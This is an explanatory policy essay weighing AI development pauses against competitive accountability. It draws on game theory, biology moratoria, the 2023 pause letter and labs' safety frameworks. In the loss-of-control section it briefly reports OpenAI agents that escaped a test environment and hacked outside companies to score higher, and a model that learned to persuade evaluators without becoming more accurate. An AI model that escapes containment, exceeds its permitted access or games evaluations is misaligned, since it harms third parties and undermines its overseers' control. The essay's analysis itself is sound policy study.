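# Moratorium or competitive accountability: two responses to catastrophic risk from advanced AI development

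## Catastrophic AI risk, racing developers and the two responses

A few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are frontier developers, meaning that they build AI models at or near the highest level of capability. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of a California statute, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Many researchers, and the heads of several of these companies, believe that such models could cause a catastrophe and that competition between developers makes one more likely. Two responses recur in the debate. One is to stop or slow development for a time. The other is to let development continue, but give rival developers and outside inspectors the access,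 motive and means to expose and punish dangerous conduct.

### The harms people fear

Definitions of "catastrophic" vary widely. California's statute sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about outcomes such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reserves the word for events that kill at least 100 million people or do comparable moral damage. The argument over a halt mostly concerns the upper end of this range: mass death, a lasting loss of human control, or irreparable damage.

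Some of these harms would come from misuse, in which a terrorist group or a government uses a capable model to design a pathogen or run a cyberattack. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

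Loss of control can happen without a malicious user. The *International AI Safety Report* uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The cause it discusses most is misalignment, a gap between the goals or behaviour of an AI system and what its developers intended. Training can produce such gaps because developers can usually reward only an approximation of what they want. In one experiment, a model trained with feedback on its answers got better at convincing human evaluators that it was right, but its answers did not become more accurate. A system can also learn the wrong behaviour from its training data. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

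A system with a bad goal is harmless if it can do little. To escape control, it would also need the ability to defeat oversight and an opportunity to do so, such as access to cloud computing or a power grid. The experts judged, on evidence up to December 2025, that existing systems lacked the ability. That judgment now looks less secure. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Nothing close to a catastrophe followed. People might also give up control on purpose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes the deliberate release of highly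 autonomous systems among the possible routes to loss of control.

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their more capable successors, would make all of this harder to manage. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has argued that AI systems could before long "autonomously design, build and train more capable successors", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). Scientific American reported that by June 2026 Anthropic's model, Claude, was writing more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's systems, although Anthropic added that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable".

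The worry is that oversight will fall behind, because people need time to test a model and understand its faults, and a new generation could arrive before they have finished with the last one. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) works through a scenario in which AI goes from automating the work of machine learning engineers to surpassing human scientists in every field. At full speed, this takes 18 months, with about 15 months for the first half of the gain in capability and about three for the second. Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger falls in those last three months.

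### Why competition may raise the risk

A developer that holds a model back for more testing may lose customers to one that does not. If each developer cuts precautions because the others do, the result is a race to the bottom. Competition might also push standards up, which some developers call a race to the top. Even a developer that takes the danger seriously has an incentive to speed up, because doing so improves its own odds of winning the market, while a catastrophe would harm everyone. In Gan's model, each of three competing labs therefore counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds and ignores harm to people outside the industry.

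According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), racing also leaves less time for research on alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as intended), increases secrecy, and may let the least cautious developer decide the outcome for everyone. Some experimental evidence suggests that pressure leads to recklessness. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who fell behind chose unsafe development more often, though a stylised game is weak evidence of how a company's board would act.

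Expert opinion supports the same conclusion. The panel that Saeri and colleagues assembled estimated a 16.6 percent chance that competition between developers or states would cause catastrophic harm within five years if governments and companies add no new precautions. This figure is an average of the panelists' beliefs, and there is no track record to support it.

### A race between two developers

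A table shows how two developers can end up in a race that neither wants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use its numbers to explain why some people favour racing, a view they then dispute. Higher numbers are better for the developer concerned, and only their order matters.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

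If developer B holds back, developer A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. Racing is better for A in both cases, and B faces the same payoffs. In this prisoner's dilemma, both therefore race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

A halt that binds both developers removes the option to race. Only the top left cell remains, and each developer gets 3. If the halt binds A but leaves B free to race, the result is the top right cell, which is the worst in the table for A.

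Accountability leaves the options in place and makes careless racing pay less. Here "holding back" means developing with proper precautions, and "racing" means cutting them. Suppose that a developer who cuts precautions can expect to lose an amount *c* because rivals or inspectors may catch it:

- Against a careful rival, racing now pays 4 − *c*. That is worse than the 3 for taking care once *c* is above 1.
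- Against another racer, racing pays 2 − *c*. That is worse than the 0 for taking care only once *c* is above 2.

With *c* between 1 and 2, a developer takes care if it expects the other to do so and races if it does not. With *c* above 2, it takes care whatever the other does. The expected loss is the chance of detection multiplied by the size of the penalty, so the penalty must be larger when detection is less likely. If inspectors catch only one careless developer in four, the penalty must exceed 8 for the expected loss to exceed 2. That is twice what a developer can gain by racing alone.

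This all assumes that the table describes the real situation, which depends on how large the risk is. In the experimental game mentioned above, two players who always develop safely can expect 59 points each. Two who always develop unsafely can expect 68 points each, multiplied by the chance that they avoid disaster. Racing therefore gives both players a higher expected score unless the risk of disaster exceeds about 13 percent. A developer who puts the risk at 2 percent sees no dilemma and no reason for a halt. Much of the disagreement about pausing is about how large the risk is.

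If the risk is high enough, even the temptation to race alone disappears. Suppose that the danger of racing alone lowers its payoff from 4 to 2.5. Each developer then prefers to hold back, provided that the other does. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) think something like this may describe the leading companies. They cite an exchange at Davos in January 2026, when someone asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he answered, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. These remarks don't commit either company to pausing, but if both men meant them, each lacks assurance that the other would stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that learn too slowly that a rival has stopped can keep racing for ever, even though both would rather stop together.

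### Moratorium and pacing

A moratorium, or pause, is an agreed or imposed halt to a defined kind of AI development. Proposals vary in what they stop, whom they bind, how long they last and what ends them. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) discusses two well-known examples that differ on nearly all of these points. An open letter of March 2023 asked AI labs for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. A statement of October 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all fields. The ban would have no fixed period and would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work could proceed safely and controllably and the public strongly supported it. A fixed pause ends whether or not anyone has become safer, but a ban with these conditions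 might never end.

The most difficult question about a halt has been whom it would bind. According to Anthropic, as summarised by Quartz (2026), a pause by one lab would mainly change who leads the field. Employees across the leading companies made much the same point in 2026.

Gan distinguishes the hazard of training a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, from the hazard of using existing models. A complete halt removes the first hazard at once, but the second continues, shrinking as safety research goes on. Meanwhile, the stock of chips keeps growing, so developers who resume work have more computing power than when they stopped.

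Pacing means slowing the rate at which capabilities improve, without halting development. In Fudenberg and Koh's model (*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, 2026), each firm picks a speed between zero, a pause, and one, an all-out race. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a steady rate between those two speeds, and firms that advance exactly in step with it run no risk of disaster. Gan's scenario suggests that a common limit on the share of computing power that labs devote to research would stretch the 18 months to 69 and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 4. Gan took the 75 percent from a published scenario as an input, so the size of the fall is more informative than either figure.

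### Competitive accountability

Competitive accountability is an arrangement in which rivals, or others who gain by exposing failure, can detect a developer's dangerous conduct and penalize it. For example, if developers jointly owned the company that insured them, they would share its losses, so each would have a financial reason to monitor the others closely.

Self-regulation lacks this feature because the developer both writes the rules and judges whether it has kept them. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, which are policies that set out which safeguards each dangerous capability calls for. But there is no established mechanism for checking, before a model is released, the developer's decision that the remaining risk is acceptable.

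Under state licensing, a developer must get permission from an official before it acts, and the official need not have a competitive stake in finding fault. California's statute requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It does not require permission to train a model or establish a system of inspection by rivals, but competitors and critics could still use the published material to look for faults.

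Holding labs accountable for care does not by itself limit their speed. In Gan's scenario, forcing every lab to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, five times the baseline, lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to about 54 percent, because the labs keep racing. An inspector who could stop a particular model could limit speed, but that would be fairly close to a halt.

The rivals in such an arrangement are normally companies, which can be penalized because they have customers, money and legal duties. The writer David Brin would extend accountability to a more speculative form of rivalry, in which one AI system watches another for deception or sabotage. Competition between companies does not guarantee this kind of check, because competing firms' models can have the same blind spots. The *International AI Safety Report* cites research in which separately developed models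 seemed to process information in similar ways, and warns of shared vulnerabilities.

The main argument for a halt is that people usually make technology safe by correcting its failures, but nobody could correct a failure that ended human control. A halt would give people more time before such a failure could happen. The July 2026 statement by employees of the leading companies, reproduced by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, asks for "the option to buy time". Supporters of racing dispute how useful that time would be. They reply that alignment researchers need to study the most capable models, in which case a halt would also slow safety work.

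The main argument for accountability is that many people check the work and that it can start without universal agreement. Two companies and an inspector would be enough to begin, and a competitor may easily see a fault that one team has missed or hidden. The difficulty is that a fine is useless after a disaster that has destroyed the company and everyone who might collect it, so rivals and inspectors have to catch carelessness while it is still causing only near misses.

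## The six-month pause proposed in 2023 and its precedents in biology

Biologists have several times halted experiments they thought might be dangerous, and people who want to pause AI often cite these precedents. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from new technology, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause. When critics asked whether this had been done before, the institute cited the 1975 Asilomar conference in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). A footnote to the letter also mentions gain-of-function research on viruses. The US government stopped funding some of this research in 2014.

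### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1978

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces concern about it to 1971, when Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. A biologist who heard of the plan feared that the altered bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene among people, and Mertz gave up the experiment. By 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had shown that bacteria would copy DNA assembled in a test tube, and the simplicity of their method alarmed other biologists.

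In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked scientists worldwide to voluntarily put off two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The halt would last until someone had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules from spreading. Berg's group conceded that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the delay would mean losing some worthwhile science.

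The moratorium letter was a narrow request. Berg later recalled, in the DNA Learning Center's *The moratorium letter regarding risky experiments, Paul Berg*, that the group did not think every conceivable experiment was dangerous. The group asked only for caution in work with other kinds of animal DNA. Many scientists still protested, but everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

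Seven months later, 155 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what to do next. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* records 83 participants from American institutions, 51 from institutions abroad and 21 from the news media. Groups of specialists had drafted proposals in advance, and between sessions some participants worked on designs for bacteria that would be safer to use. On the last day, an overwhelming majority agreed by show of hands that most of the research could go ahead, provided that each experiment included adequate containment, though a few experiments remained off limits. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* explains that the stringency of the containment was to match the estimated risk as closely as possible.

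The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research in America, turned the principle into detailed guidelines in 1976. Each experiment received two ratings:

- **Physical containment** ran from P1, ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, with airlocks, protective clothing and showers on the way out.
- **Biological containment** ran from EK1, a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* that rarely colonises the human bowel, to EK3. At EK2, researchers had to use a weakened strain of which only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 required them to confirm the weakness by feeding the bacteria to animals.

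Congress and the states considered laws but passed none. NIH could enforce its guidelines by withholding money.

Biologists learned little from the halt itself about how dangerous the experiments were. They used the time mainly to agree on rules, and learned about the danger afterwards by doing experiments under those rules. *Trust in Science* quotes Philippe Kourilsky, who attended the conference, asking at the time how anyone could find out the real risk without experimenting, and so without taking at least a little of that risk. In one experiment under the rules, the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO) tested whether DNA from a mouse tumour virus became more infectious when joined to other DNA. None of the combinations was as infectious as the virus's own DNA.

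In December 1978, NIH substantially relaxed its guidelines and suggested that those who wanted special precautions should now have to justify them. Rivalry between countries also contributed. Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025), in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, describe how EMBO pressed the Americans to loosen the rules and then urged European governments to follow, so that their biologists would not be at a disadvantage. In late 1977, French regulators approved an experiment at the P3 level that American rules allowed only at P4. The new evidence and the competition both favored looser rules, so it is hard to tell how much the evidence alone would have loosened them.

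### The gain-of-function funding pause, 2014 to 2017

Gain-of-function research alters an organism to give it a new or stronger ability. Such work made headlines in 2012 after two groups enabled the H5N1 bird flu virus to spread through the air between ferrets. According to Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*, that led to a year-long moratorium on H5N1 research. A broader pause followed on October 17, 2014, after a series of safety incidents at US government laboratories.

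According to *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014), from the federal health department (HHS), the government stopped releasing new money for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them through the air. NIH wrote to the leaders of 18 projects that might fall under the pause. Researchers working under government contracts had to stop, while those with existing grants were asked to pause voluntarily. Work on isolated genes and computer models could continue, and the head of a funding agency could exempt a project that was urgently necessary for public health or national security.

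The pause applied only to government funding, so it did not bind laboratories with other sources of money. NIH also continued to assess and fund some gain-of-function experiments throughout the pause, as its director, Francis Collins, acknowledged in Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*.

Officials planned a 12-month review, but it took 38 months. A federal advisory board commissioned a 1,000-page risk-benefit assessment and a paper on ethics, and the National Academies held two symposia. The board delivered its recommendations in 2016. The pause ended on December 19, 2017, when the health department issued a six-page framework with eight criteria for funding. Among other things, the criteria required that a project's likely benefits justify its risks and that no safer method could answer the same question equally well.

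Some of the experts who had pushed for the review were unimpressed. In CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch called the framework "a small step forward". He pointed out that a researcher who asks whether a particular strain can easily evolve to spread between ferrets can be certain of the answer only by doing the dangerous experiment, so the "no safer alternative" test is always met. Tom Inglesby, who directs a health security centre at Johns Hopkins University, would have kept the pause until officials had shown that the framework worked.

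The biologists at Asilomar had a strong reason to finish quickly because they had stopped their own work, and experiments could largely answer the question they faced. The later reviewers had to decide whether the knowledge gained from making a virus more dangerous was worth the risk, and 1,000 pages of analysis did not settle that.

### The letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange this quickly, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium." Labs could still sell and study their existing systems, and research on smaller models could continue.

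Nobody can know how powerful a model will be before training it, so the institute suggested basing the limit on the amount of computation used in training. Most researchers regarded this as a reasonable guide to a model's power.

During the pause, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, with outside experts auditing compliance. The protocols were meant to ensure that systems following them were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large collections of computing power, auditing and certification, and liability for harm caused by AI. Much of this would hold developers accountable. The letter proposed a halt partly to give people time to build the means of inspection, so it treated the two responses as compatible.

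The institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, among others. It eventually received 31,810 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Some early signatures were false because the text had leaked onto social media before the institute was ready to check names.

No developer paused, and no government imposed the moratorium. According to Longterm Wiki's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the companies continued to speed up development and invested heavily in infrastructure. The institute had suspected that the labs would welcome a pause but felt unable to stop alone. The remarks by Hassabis and Amodei at Davos in 2026 suggest that the institute was at least partly right, though the letter gave neither of them any assurance that the other would pause.

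Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about AI for more than two decades, objected that the letter's proposal was too weak. He thought nobody was close to knowing how to safely build a system much smarter than people, and that six months would not change that. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, and argued that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. Critics of the letter saw this as a sign of where talk of a pause would lead. The R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause*, by three policy analysts who had served on a US Chamber of Commerce commission on AI, opened with the proposal for airstrikes and called for a pause on "dystopian AI thinking" instead.

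### Why biologists complied in 1974

David Brin, who would rather have AI systems hold one another to account, accepts that the DNA moratorium worked but doubts that anyone could repeat it. In an excerpt from his 2026 book, published in Metro Silicon Valley as *AI Risks, Jobs and the Future of Humanity*, he writes that the moratorium succeeded because all the important players were "known, transparent and mature" and still few in number, and adds that their governments had agreed to it. He thinks AI meets none of these conditions.

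The small number of participants cannot explain the difference. The research community was small by the standards of a modern industry, but there were also very few companies able to train a model beyond GPT-4 in early 2023, as the Future of Life Institute stressed at the time.

The claim about transparency is harder to defend. In November 1974, four months into the halt, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic techniques of recombinant DNA. The application named as inventors Cohen and Boyer, who had both signed the letter calling for the halt. Yi found that Berg knew about the application before Asilomar and worried that publicity would derail the talks on safety. Most researchers learned of it only later. When a former collaborator asked Cohen about the patent at the conference, Cohen refused to discuss it. In Europe, some scientists suspected that the Americans were running a "closed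 shop", exploring their early results while a moratorium kept others out. Cassata and de Chadarevian found no proof that this was the intention, but the suspicion was widespread enough for a leading Swiss biologist to mention it in an interview in 1975.

Governments also did little to bring the halt about. Britain set up an expert committee the day after the letter appeared, but Western European governments as a group first became involved in the conference in December 1974, when they agreed to cover some travel costs.

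The biologists' maturity did not last once there was money to be made. After Asilomar, several laboratories raced to clone the gene for insulin, which drug companies hoped to manufacture in bacteria. In early 1977 a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, used a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that carries genes into bacteria, before NIH had certified it. His laboratory discovered the breach in February and continued to work with the results for some time before destroying them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory at the same university reported that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". The NIH guidelines did not apply to private companies that took no NIH money.

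A simpler explanation is that biologists gave up little by complying in 1974. The halt covered two kinds of experiment for seven months, almost nobody had a product to sell, and American biologists depended on a single agency for their funding. This supports Brin's doubts about an AI moratorium, but not for the reason he gives. The heads of AI companies may be just as responsible as the biologists were, but they would have far more to lose by stopping.

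### What the extra time would be for

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued for slowing down AI development, but he thought the 2023 proposal had "made little sense". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) questioned what anyone would have done with the time. He wrote that models in 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of serious deception or cyberattacks. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

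He thinks this has changed because current models misbehave in ways researchers can study. He cites the escape of OpenAI's agents from their test environment and says milder incidents have occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. He believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if a slowdown gave them an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability. He wants developers to slow down together and let outside evaluators confirm it, but he does not ask them to stop training.

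In *We're Not Ready*, published in autumn 2023, Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote that researchers could already learn "a huge amount" from existing models, though others working on these questions thought the models were too weak to teach them much. He also thought it was hard to rule out catastrophic risks from a modestly larger model. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

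Events have supported Amodei on the second point, since the successors to GPT-4 did not cause a catastrophe. But his objection addresses only some of the reasons for a pause. Karnofsky was also worried about information security, because thieves who stole a model could keep improving it, and he expected adequate protection to take years to build. The 2023 letter called for regulators, auditors and public funding for safety research. None of this work had to wait for models that could deceive people. Amodei himself writes that society needs more time for public deliberation, which was as true in 2023 as in 2026.

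The institute weakened its case by choosing six months. It admitted in its answers to critics that the work would "undoubtedly take longer" and hoped that a pause would build political will. The review of virus research, which covered a few dozen projects at most, took more than three years.

Other critics doubted that a pause was the right way to learn. Reason's *Elon Musk, Andrew Yang, and Steve Wozniak Propose an A.I. 'Pause.'* argued that people are very bad at foreseeing disasters and make progress by trial and error. It endorsed OpenAI's policy of releasing weaker systems first, so that society would have more than one chance to get a powerful one right. The history of recombinant DNA partly supports this view, since experiments showed that the fears were exaggerated. But the biologists did those experiments in sealed laboratories with weakened bacteria, after agreeing on what to do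 if they were wrong. Trial and error is a good policy only if people can survive the errors, and the dispute is over whether that holds for advanced AI.

### Losing ground to less careful developers

A pause that binds only some developers may give the lead to those who care least about safety. Analysts writing for the R Street Institute feared that a halt in democratic countries would erode those countries' advantage over China. They noted that the Soviet Union had ignored a treaty against biological weapons and accelerated its programme. *Reason* argued that China was unlikely to agree to a moratorium and that it would be better for American and European laboratories to develop powerful AI first.

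The Future of Life Institute replied that six months was too short for anyone to catch up, and that nobody wins by building a system they cannot control. The first argument depends on the pause being short, but the institute had already conceded that developing the protocols would take longer. Extending the pause until they were ready would give rivals time to catch up. The second argument holds if the next system is uncontrollable, but a government that doubts this will still see an advantage in building it first.

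The same problem can arise within a country. Karnofsky worried that poorly designed rules would work like an honour system, in which only people who took the risks seriously would drop out of AI development. Brin expects a resented moratorium to drive talented researchers into secret laboratories. He cites the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen, who helped China build its missiles after the anti-communist campaigns of the 1950s drove him out of the United States.

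All of these are objections to a partial pause. They are much weaker if every serious developer stops and can confirm that the others have stopped too. The letter therefore called for a pause that was verifiable and included all key actors, but it did not explain how anyone would verify it.

A pause would also have a drawback even if everyone complied. The R Street analysts had heard from doctors who used AI to detect strokes and cancers early, and they argued that a pause might delay treatments that would save lives. Since the pause proposed in the letter did not apply to existing systems, six months would have delayed only the benefits of more powerful ones. That loss could become very large if a pause lasted many years.

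### A pause that never ends

Some critics feared that a temporary pause would become permanent. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, the German government suspended some nuclear power for three months, which became part of a complete phase-out. Bans on cloning people and on editing the genes of human embryos have no end date in many countries. People who support a ban for other reasons, such as protecting jobs, may help to keep it in place.

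A pause on AI development seems especially likely to outlast its intended term because nobody knows how to prove that a powerful system is safe. If a model might be hiding its intentions, even a long series of clean tests would leave some doubt. A rule that training may resume only once systems are "safe beyond a reasonable doubt" could therefore extend the pause for decades.

A very long ban would also become harder to enforce. If the price of computing keeps halving every two to three years and an international agreement makes chips ten times as expensive, falling prices would cancel out the increase within seven to ten years. Better training methods, which can come from small teams that are hard to monitor, would shorten that time. Critics conclude that governments could sustain a worldwide ban for generations only with very intrusive surveillance.

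Both biological pauses ended, and each had an achievable condition for ending. The 1974 halt led to a conference, and the funding pause was to end when the government adopted a policy. The funding pause showed that a pause tied to an official process lasts as long as the process does. An expiry date would prevent this, since supporters would have to win the argument again to extend the pause, but it might let development restart before anyone was ready.

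Some people favor a very long halt. Yudkowsky asked for an indefinite ban from the start, and more than 134,000 people have signed the 2025 call for an open-ended prohibition on superintelligence. Karnofsky thought it might be right to spend decades either paused or alternating between small increases in scale and further pauses. Whether decades of delay are justified depends on how likely one thinks catastrophe is, because many people would die in the meantime of diseases that AI might have cured.

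### Faster progress after a pause

A ban on large training runs would not stop companies from making chips or researchers from finding more efficient methods. When the ban ended, developers could use all the accumulated chips and methods at once. People who write about AI policy call this build-up an overhang.

The effect grows with the length of a pause. Suppose that each year the supply of chips doubles and better methods halve the computation needed for a given result. The effective computing power available to developers then grows fourfold a year. After a six-month pause, they could train a model with twice the effective computing power they had when they stopped, and after a two-year pause, with 16 times as much.

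On these assumptions, developers end up no further ahead than they would have been without the pause. People gain two years of safety research on the older models but lose the series of intermediate models, each of which they could have tested before moving to the next. Whether this is a good exchange depends on how much researchers can learn from existing models, the question that divided Amodei and Karnofsky. A pause might also reduce the build-up, because companies have less reason to buy chips they cannot use for training.

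Biology offers only weak evidence on whether research surges after a pause. The National Library of Medicine judged that the 1974 halt slowed research briefly, and it was probably too short and too narrow to cause a surge. The funding pause is a closer parallel. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, whose H5N1 experiments had helped to start the controversy, told CIDRAP that his group had been identifying mutations that help bird flu viruses to work in mammalian cells. This research was permitted during the pause and used a system without live virus. When the pause ended, he planned to propose testing those mutations in the virus itself.

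One remedy is to stop the build-up as well. Karnofsky's preferred pause would be worldwide, backed by regulations, and would cover production of the most useful chips and major improvements in methods as well as larger models. It would end when developers could advance some distance with negligible risk of catastrophe, and would resume before they went any further. Advancing in steps would produce the intermediate models that a sudden restart skips. But this pause would require far more of governments than the one proposed in the 2023 letter. One reader of Karnofsky's post objected that halting chip production for more than ten years would effectively dismantle companies such as Nvidia, and doubted that the public would support it.

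Karnofsky did not expect to get the pause he wanted, and he was unsure whether a weaker one would help. He thought a US law against training runs larger than any so far would probably be good if it had broad public support, even with weak enforcement and no limits on chips, because it would show other countries how seriously Americans took the danger. He thought a pause by executive order that the next president would probably overturn was a bad idea, because it might lead to a faster and more hostile race and make its supporters look as if they had cried wolf. He was more hopeful about persuading companies to commit in advance to pausing under stated conditions, since even people who thought the danger was remote might agree to stop if it appeared.

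## AI companies' promises to pause, and what happened to them

Several AI companies have promised to stop work on a model if it becomes too dangerous for the safeguards they have. Anthropic made the first such promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. By early 2026 eleven other companies had adopted frontier safety frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Such a promise is easy to keep until a model approaches that point, which happened at both Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026.

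### How a frontier safety framework works

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force from May of that year, shows the usual logic. For weapons of mass destruction, it worked as follows:

1. Anthropic set a capability threshold. The first was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
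2. Employees fully tested any model that was notably more capable than the last one they had tested in this way, or once six months of better techniques for using a model had built up. They were to test it without its safety training, which might obscure what it could do.
3. If they could not show that the model was well below the threshold, Anthropic treated it as having crossed. The model then needed stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft by criminals and most other attackers.
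4. If those safeguards were not ready, executives could approve temporary measures that gave the same assurance. Failing that, Anthropic would withdraw the model or delete it. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until its security was good enough.

The third step put the burden of proof on Anthropic by counting an inconclusive test as a failed one. The fourth required a pause in training only until Anthropic had adequate protection against theft, even if its protection against misuse was unfinished. The chief executive and a designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, made the final decisions at each stage.

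Anthropic activated the stricter safeguards in May 2025. It had them ready, so it did not have to stop.

### The pause clauses compared

OpenAI published its equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. It has two danger levels, High and Critical. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards" that are good enough (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*). Taken literally, this would let OpenAI resume once it had written the standards, even if it had not yet met them.

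*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., December 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 percent and OpenAI second with 33 percent. Google DeepMind scored 20 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best provision from each of its peers would have scored 54 percent.

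One criterion was whether a company had a clear policy of pausing development when it could not achieve the required safeguards. The highest score was 50 percent, which four companies received. The other eight, including Google DeepMind, scored 25 percent or less.

| Company | Promise to stop | Main weakness | Score for pausing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2025 policy) | Pause training of comparable or stronger models until security is adequate | Could lower its requirements if a rival lacked equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk | 50% |
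| OpenAI | Halt further development at the Critical level | Does not cover withdrawing a model already in use | 50% |
| Meta | Stop development if safeguards fail | Applies only if the model "uniquely" enables the harm | 50% |
| xAI | "May" temporarily shut a system down | The risk must be "material and unjustifiable" | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | No clear, binding commitment to halt | Much left to the company's discretion | 25% or less |

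Google DeepMind covers more types of danger than most of its competitors, but it says only that it "may include" the safeguards it describes once a model reaches a critical level. For misalignment, it calls its thresholds exploratory and sets no standard for acceptable risk.

These scores measure what companies wrote, and a company could behave better or worse than its framework. They are also fairly coarse. xAI received as much credit for writing "may" as OpenAI did for writing "halt", although "may" leaves xAI free to do nothing.

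The law has begun to give such documents some force. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own published framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. For a company above the statute's revenue threshold, one fine would be less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue. Anthropic publishes a separate document to meet its legal duties, so breaking the promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy may not lead to a fine.

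### Anthropic drops its promise

Anthropic replaced its safety policy on February 24, 2026. In the original version, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic wrote that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures could not keep up. The 2025 version began with a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

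Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains no such commitment. The company kept its existing safeguards but moved the stricter ones that future models would need into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It hopes to promote these recommendations but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". They include protecting models from theft by most hostile governments, which Anthropic previously required of itself.

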